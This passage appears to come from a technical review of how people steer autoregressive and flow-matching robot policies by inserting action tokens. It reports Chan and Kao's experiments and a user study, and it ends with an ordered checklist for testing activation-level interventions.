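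Chan and Kao tested this with four blocks around a bowl and an instruction that didn't specify which block to pick up. They inserted tokens for one direction and counted how often the robot moved the block on that side. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the hand travelled.

| Tokens inserted | Intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
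| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

One token was not enough to convey the direction reliably. With more tokens, the policy had less room to refine the movement, and the hand sometimes overshot the block. Full sequences had 8 to 36 tokens, so two tokens left most of the sequence to the policy.

When Chan and Kao inserted the two tokens later in the sequence, the robot still put a block in the bowl but followed the intended direction less often. They conclude that low-frequency tokens are better for steering. But the test favours that result, because a constant velocity has no high-frequency content to insert.

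To check whether the inserted tokens had also made the policy ignore the scene, Chan and Kao measured how uncertain the policy was about each later token in 80 trials. Uncertainty was low for the token right after the insertion, then rose again, so the policy didn't just continue with one fixed sequence. In another test, $\pi_0$-FAST picked up the wrong block every time for two of four instructions. Inserting tokens for moving towards the correct block raised success to 100% for both, with fewer than a quarter of all tokens inserted.

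Seven people then used the method on two household tasks, inserting four tokens per key press:

| Task and measure | Policy alone | With a person steering |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a drawer and close it, success | 10.0% | 72.5% |
| Same task, median time when successful | 74 s | 42 s |
| Swap two sponges using a spare plate, progress | 16.7% | 93.8% |

Progress on the sponge task is the share of its three moves that the robot completed. The policy alone averaged half a move and never finished the swap, while people averaged 2.8 moves.

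Some of these gains come from the person's own knowledge. $\pi_0$-FAST has no memory, so it can't remember where the sponges started, but a person can. Chan and Kao did not test controlling the arm directly with the same keyboard, so it is unclear how much the policy contributed. They argue that direct control would have slammed the drawer, whereas the policy closed it gently.

Still, the study shows that autoregressive decoding can help an intervention. Because each token depends on earlier ones, errors spread, but the policy also adapts the rest of its movement to a correction. The method only works for instructions that someone can express as a movement, so researchers can't use it to directly request more careful behaviour or to test what an internal feature represents.

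*Flow Control* (Kao, Chan and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to the continuous policy $\pi_{0.5}$ by replacing the starting noise with the user's command. Flow matching adds no further noise, so the final action depends on the starting point and the command still influences it. This dependence is a source of error when researchers copy activations. A standard diffusion policy adds new noise at every step, which gradually erases the command's influence. In a study with 16 people, steering $\pi_{0.5}$ this way significantly increased both its success rate and its speed.

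### An order for testing an intervention

The cheapest tests can rule out many explanations before a robot has to attempt any tasks:

1. **Run the model with an unedited reconstruction.** Under replacement write-back, any loss comes from the SAE. Under residual write-back, the output should be exactly the same as before. A deliberately large edit should then change it. In some robot models, the code that runs the policy bypasses the place where researchers usually attach an edit, and an edit that never reaches the policy looks just like one that the argmax absorbs.
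2. **Compare the tokens on identical inputs.** Use recorded images or prompts, and supply the same earlier tokens to both versions. Count how many choices change, how far each one moves and whether the changes share a direction. If none change, check whether the target token's logit has risen. For a flow-matching policy, compare the commands using the same starting noise.
3. **Try random changes of the same size.** They should also vary in the same directions as real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim's GPT-2 tests showed. On a physical arm, Grant and colleagues found that copied activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one test and 18 of 26 in another. Random vectors of equal length did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23.
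4. **Run complete tasks.** Measure both the intended change in behaviour and the success rate, and let a language model write until it stops. With 100 attempts and a success rate near 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points, so smaller losses need more attempts.
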